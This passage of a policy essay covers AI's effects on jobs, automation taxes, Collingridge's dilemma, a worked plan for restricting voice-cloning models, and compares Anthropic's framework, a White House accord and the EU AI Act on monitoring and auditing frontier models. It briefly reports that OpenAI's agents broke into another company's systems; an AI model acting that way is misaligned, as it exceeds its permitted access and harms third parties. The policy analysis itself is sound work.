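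Suppose an automating tool would add $100 million to a country's income, with owners gaining $140 million and workers losing $40 million. A tool designed to support workers would add only $80 million, with owners gaining $60 million and workers $20 million. If transfers cost nothing, the automating tool is better, because the government can move $60 million from owners to workers, leaving owners $80 million ahead and workers $20 million ahead. But if 40 cents of every dollar taken are lost to administration and the harm that taxes do, the government has to take $100 million from owners to deliver the same $60 million. Owners then gain only $40 million, which is $20 million less than with the supporting tool, and workers gain the same $20 million either way. In this invented example, steering development toward the supporting tool is better whenever more than 25 cents of each dollar taken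 are lost.

Parliamentary debates rarely mention compensation, which strengthens the case for steering, because a transfer that never passes gives workers nothing. But steering requires knowing in advance which tools will augment workers and which will replace them, and Noah Smith doubts that anyone can. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering becomes more valuable as technology begins to reduce the value of labour, but that beyond a certain point redistribution should take over. Once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply than people, designing tools to keep people useful sacrifices more and more output, and it makes more sense to give people an income from another source.

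### Objections to taxing automation

A tax on automation could make a country poorer. The basic version of the layoff model assumes that AI does each task more cheaply but produces no more than a person would, so it can't show this effect. If automated tasks produced 20% more and the tax still cut automation from 48% to 30%, output would be about 3% lower. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare leaves out some of what consumers gain from more productive AI. A legislature should therefore count cheaper services as a benefit, especially for people on low incomes, before it decides there is too much automation.

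Companies could also move the work abroad. A firm that pays tax for replacing a clerk in Ohio could close its office there and buy the same service from a foreign supplier. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, like the carbon charges that some governments use or plan. Charging the buyer of an automated service, wherever the supplier is, would be harder to avoid, but officials would need to know how a foreign company had produced the service. The risk is much smaller for work that must be done in a particular place, such as driving a lorry or caring for a patient.

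The hardest practical problem is deciding what counts as automation. A tax on AI-related layoffs would give companies a reason to attribute layoffs to other causes, and it would miss the young people they never hired. A new company that used AI from the start would pay nothing because it had replaced nobody. Some proposals would instead tax AI use by the token, which is easy to measure. But this would tax AI that helps a mechanic diagnose a fault at the same rate as AI that replaces the mechanic, and augmentation is the more common use on Claude.ai.

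Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that payroll records, purchasing records and audits would allow a reasonable approximation, and that even a rough tax would bring much of the benefit. In their model the loss grows with the square of the wedge, so a tax at half the ideal rate would remove three quarters of it. This is a good answer if officials set the rate slightly wrong, but not if they tax the wrong activity, because a tax on augmentation discourages the tools that a government should want employers to choose. Required reporting would be a more sensible start. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make employers disclose AI-related layoffs. Since most of the change so far has come through hiring, any such law should also cover jobs that employers decide not to fill.

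Restrictions tend to protect people who already have jobs. A ban on replacing therapists with AI helps working therapists, but it may leave patients who can't afford a therapist without care. Rules that make layoffs expensive can also make employers more reluctant to hire. That would hurt young workers, who seem to have lost the most, while protecting experienced workers, who have lost the least.

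A government worried about young workers could pay employers to hire and train beginners. This would address a market failure, because a company that trains a junior may lose that person to a competitor, so each company would rather hire people someone else has trained. The problem may grow as AI takes over simple tasks. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy, which people have usually developed by doing junior work.

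Such a subsidy can easily waste money. If the government pays $10,000 for every junior hired, and employers would have hired nine in ten of them anyway, each additional job costs $100,000. Paying only when a company employs more juniors than before would cut the cost, though it would favour companies that were already growing. A trial that offered the subsidy to randomly chosen employers could show how many extra people they hired, and whether those people still had jobs two years later.

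## Combining the three responses and revising the choice

A government should be able to change its other AI policies as easily as it can drop a hiring subsidy that fails its trial, because it has to choose them before their effects are clear, and the models will have improved within months. Most policies will also combine restriction, adaptation and augmentation, and the right mix for a new capability is rarely still right two years later.

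### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this difficulty the "dilemma of control". People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. When it is new, they can change it easily but can't foresee what it will do to society. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

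*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everyone knows the effects, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things. Something similar could happen with jobs. A company that stops hiring juniors for ten years can't simply reverse the decision, because the people who would have become its experienced workers were never hired.

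Even a good forecast of a technology may miss its effects. Croy quotes Patrick Suppes, who predicted in 1979 that by 2020 or soon after, students would learn in dialogue with a sophisticated computer tutor. The date was about right, but nothing in the quoted passage suggests that students might have the tutor do their homework.

Collingridge therefore put little faith in better forecasts. He advised people to make decisions that let them discover a mistake quickly and correct it easily. Vetted access to a model fits this advice well because a developer can widen or narrow it within days, whereas nobody can take back published weights.

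Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that deciding how much to spend requires some forecast of how often mistakes will happen and how serious they will be. The objection is sound, but most of the advice still applies to AI. Croy thinks many technologies are in a middle state where people can predict some effects fairly reliably, and tests before release put AI models in that state for at least some dangers.

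AI is also a harder case than the car in another respect. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge could assume that somebody still had the power to change a technology while it was young. But once thousands of people have downloaded an AI model, that power may be gone before anyone knows the model's effects.

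### Restricting first and loosening on conditions

The usual sequence for a dangerous new capability is to restrict it at once, use the adaptation buffer to prepare, and lift the restriction when the preparations work. Policymakers tend to leave the last step vague. An invented example shows how to make it precise.

Suppose a new model can listen to someone for ten seconds and then hold a live telephone conversation in that person's voice. People who have lost their voices to illness could sound like themselves again, but criminals could call banks and pose as customers. Without a restriction, criminals would make 100,000 such calls a month, 5% would succeed, and each success would cost $2,000, so monthly losses would total $10 million. If developers offered the feature only to customers they had checked, criminal calls would fall by 80%, and legitimate users would lose $1 million a month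 in value.

Harm prevented each month = calls stopped × success rate × loss per success

Banks can lower the success rate by hanging up and calling the customer back on a registered number. As that rate falls, the restriction prevents less harm.

| Share of calls that succeed | Harm the restriction prevents | Value of uses lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8 million | $1 million |
| 2% | $3.2 million | $1 million |
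| 0.625% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 0.25% | $0.4 million | $1 million |

The restriction stops being worthwhile when the success rate falls below 0.625%, so a regulator can use that figure as the threshold for loosening it. The regulator can measure the rate by making test calls to banks.

| Part of the plan | Entry for live voice copying |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Developers offer the feature only to checked customers, who must show that the person copied has agreed |
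| Adaptation | Banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity and call customers back |
| Design | Banks that use the model in their call centres report staff numbers and vacancies every quarter |
| Trigger for tightening | 20 or more of 1,000 test calls succeed in any month |
| Trigger for loosening | 5 or fewer of 1,000 test calls succeed in two consecutive months |
| Trigger for emergency spending | An open-weight model can do the same |
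| Responsible body | The bank regulator, which makes the calls, publishes the results and can give orders to both banks and developers |
| Budget | $3 million a year from a levy on developers, for test calls and help to small banks; large banks pay for their own changes |
| Review date | Six months after the start; the restriction expires after twelve unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons |

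The two thresholds are set far apart so that small chance variations in the test results don't switch the restriction on and off. Loosening the restriction also takes two good months in a row, because one could be luck. If the true success rate were 1%, a round of 1,000 calls would show five or fewer successes about 7% of the time, but two rounds in a row would do so less than 0.5% of the time. One bad month is enough to tighten it, since the restriction costs less than the fraud it would prevent.

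An open-weight release should be a separate trigger for revising the choice because it makes the restriction less effective without making anyone safer. If the restriction then stopped only 10% of criminal calls, at a 5% success rate it would prevent $1 million of harm a month, no more than it cost in lost uses. The banks would still lose $9 million a month. The regulator should lift the restriction in that case too, but it should also speed up the call-backs, and it needs the money and authority for this before any release.

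A government should tighten restrictions on much weaker evidence for biological weapons than for bank fraud, because a bank can repay stolen money but nobody can undo an epidemic. To test the safeguards against biological weapons, an inspector can send a suspicious order to a DNA supplier and see whether the supplier stops it. When the government loosens restrictions, it should start with the steps that are easiest to reverse: first wider access for vetted users, then general access through a monitored service, and last the publication of the model's weights.

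Reviews need to be frequent. If they were five years apart, each would come too late for several generations of models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the proposals in an earlier report by the House AI task force had been "rendered obsolete", partly by technical progress.

### How the responses interfere with each other

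Restricting access to the strongest AI models gives an advantage to the companies and governments that still have it, and makes it harder for everyone else to prepare for capabilities they can't see. In September 2026, a group of AI policy advocates wrote to President Trump about this kind of problem. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and raised concerns about a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

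Early access for defenders solves part of the problem, mainly for the organisations that get it. A small bank outside such a programme may not know that voices have become easy to copy until it loses money. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing what a withheld model did in tests, without the details that would help an attacker. They should also say what they use the model for internally, since a long gap between private and public models would leave outsiders preparing for the wrong threat.

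A restriction that works can also remove the pressure to adapt. In the voice example, the restriction alone would cut monthly losses from $10 million to $2 million, so the banks might conclude that the problem was under control and postpone the call-backs. A regulator that looked only at losses might agree, lift the restriction and see fraud return to its old level. Test calls avoid this mistake because they measure how well the banks resist an attack, however many attacks there are.

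Good adaptation weakens the case for restriction. This is desirable, but companies that benefit from the restriction may resist lifting it. A developer that sells vetted access may want to keep out cheaper competitors, and security firms may want to keep the work the restriction brings them. An automatic expiry date requires those who want to keep the restriction to show that it still prevents more harm than it causes.

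Augmentation is the easiest of the three responses to reverse without anyone noticing. Suppose the same bank gives its 300 call-centre workers software that suggests replies, and after a year they accept 97% of the suggestions unchanged. The bank can then change a setting to let the software answer by itself. The workers will have helped make this possible if the bank used their corrections to improve the software. A contract can require notice and consultation before such a change, and a union can ask for the acceptance rate each quarter, because a rising rate gives early warning.

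This would affect the bank's security too. An experienced worker may notice that a caller sounds right but asks odd questions. If the bank's plan against fraud relies on such workers, replacing them removes a defence the fraud department may not have known it was using.

### Anthropic's framework for advanced AI

A mixed policy needs several enforcers. A developer can restrict its own model but not a rival's, and in most countries a bank regulator can give orders to banks but not to AI companies. Employers decide how to use AI at work, sometimes together with unions or under conditions attached to public funding.

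The *Advanced AI Framework*, which the AI developer Anthropic (2026) published in June, is the most detailed recent proposal for combining restriction with adaptation. It is written mainly for the US federal government and would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and let an independent evaluator publish a review of it.

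Anthropic offers several options for stopping dangerous models. Under one, an agency could act if a company failed to publish the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company or forbid it to deploy more models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

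The framework also has options for limiting the agency's power. The agency might have to go to court to impose a penalty, and emergency measures could lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. It might also have to rely on the listed violations instead of its own assessment of the risk. That last limit protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it has a serious drawback, because the agency could do nothing about a danger its experts had found if the company and its evaluator had both missed it.

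The other half of the framework covers resilience, including DNA screening, respirator stockpiles, and engineers to help water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals. Anthropic also wants the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, each in under seven days. That would address part of the backlog that Project Glasswing exposed, although maintainers would still have to write the fixes.

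Nothing in the first half ties restrictions to progress on the second. A ban would end when the company corrected its violation, and an agency would review at least once a year which companies the rules cover, but the agency would have no rule for loosening a restriction once hospitals or DNA suppliers were ready. Anthropic also says that the most important resilience measures take years to build. An adaptation buffer lasts months, so a government would have to start on these measures before any particular model triggered a restriction.

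The computing threshold is another weakness. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that matched Grok 4 with far less computation, would fall below the threshold no matter how much its developer earned. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary.

This framework does not cover jobs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents a separate economic framework for workers. The research literature separates the two in the same way, and this separation would leave two sets of officials making rules for the same models.

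### The White House Accord

The White House took a different approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that the accord commits each company to. Each company has to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

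According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no binding deadline to finish. The commitment on board oversight is even weaker, because the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January.

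Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. A company could therefore have its controls assessed by the same firm that helped design them.

The accord gives the companies something to do within weeks, while Anthropic's framework would need a legislature to pass it. But the accord covers only its six signatories. They don't include Amazon, which released the open-weight model Ergo in December, or Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. The accord's four layers also don't include preparing anyone outside the companies. The administration has dealt with that separately, through a June executive order telling three agencies to set up a clearinghouse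 where companies can voluntarily help find and fix software flaws (CGTN, 2026).

An internal safety team is useful only if managers listen to it. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into another company's systems. The accord would not have penalised OpenAI for ignoring those concerns.

### A binding regime in Europe

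The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, uses the same threshold as Anthropic's proposal, 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities justify doing so, which addresses part of the problem that Kimi K2.5 illustrates.

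The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

| | Anthropic's framework | White House Accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A proposal | Voluntary | Binding |
| Who checks | An independent evaluator, who publishes a review | An auditor the company chooses | The Commission, which can do its own evaluations |
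| Power to stop a model | Yes, possibly only through a court | None | Yes |
| Fines | Scaled to global revenue and rising with repeated violations | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Resilience | A long list without sums of money | Not among its four layers | Not its main purpose |

The Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and a company may respond by not selling a model there. The Act covers more of the three responses than the other two texts because it also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. But it doesn't require employers to choose tools that augment their staff.

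### What each author has to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so rules on copying models through distillation would protect its business as well as the public. The largest companies can most easily afford compliance, although the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small developers. Some of Anthropic's proposals would cost it money. It says obeying a federal law should not shield a company from state-law claims, even though it warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus, according to Duball.

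The Trump administration opposes federal legislation on AI safety and wants to avoid slowing American companies in a race with China. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes preventing excessive rules as part of the task force's job. The same task force later agreed the accord's dates. The companies have an obvious reason to prefer promises to laws. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain customers from stricter standards for auditors, but her criticism of the accord is easy to check against the text. The European Union has few leading AI developers, so foreign companies bear much of the cost of its rules.

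These interests suggest which parts of the proposals deserve the closest reading, such as the evaluator's independence in Anthropic's framework and the accord's lack of penalties. They don't show that any of the proposals is wrong.

Courts can fill some of the gaps. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in, under a California law on computer access. A lawsuit can compensate victims and make other companies more careful, and it needs no new agency. But it comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. When legislatures are at an impasse, public bodies such as hospitals and schools can still set conditions for what they buy and refuse contracts that don't include them.

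### Common errors and how to recognise them

Four errors are common enough to check for in any plan, and each leaves a sign in the documents.

| Error | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction with no end condition | Nobody can name a measurement that would lift it | Add a trigger for loosening and an expiry date |
| An adaptation plan with no budget | The plan "encourages" and "supports", but names no sum and no organisation that must act | Name who pays, how much and by when |
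| "Augmentation" claimed while headcount is the target | The business case counts the savings in salaries, or vacancies disappear after the launch | Put the use of the saved time in a staffing plan and check it a year later |
| One response applied to every harm | The plan would read the same if "cheating" replaced "weapons" | Ask again whether anyone can tell harmful requests from good ones, and whether the harm comes from misuse at all |

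Good proposals can contain these errors too. The resilience half of Anthropic's framework repeatedly calls for government funding without giving any amounts, so a legislature that adopted it would still have to decide how much to spend, which is the hardest part. In a company, the document sent to the finance department is usually better evidence of headcount targets than the announcement to staff. A reviewer should look at hiring as well as layoffs.

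Policymakers who apply one response everywhere have often seen it work in one area. A ministry that has seen filters work for virology may ask developers to filter out essay requests too. Another that has watched schools adapt to chatbots may expect hospitals to adapt to cyberattacks as quickly, even though replacing a hospital's old systems may take years and a school can replace an assignment by next term.
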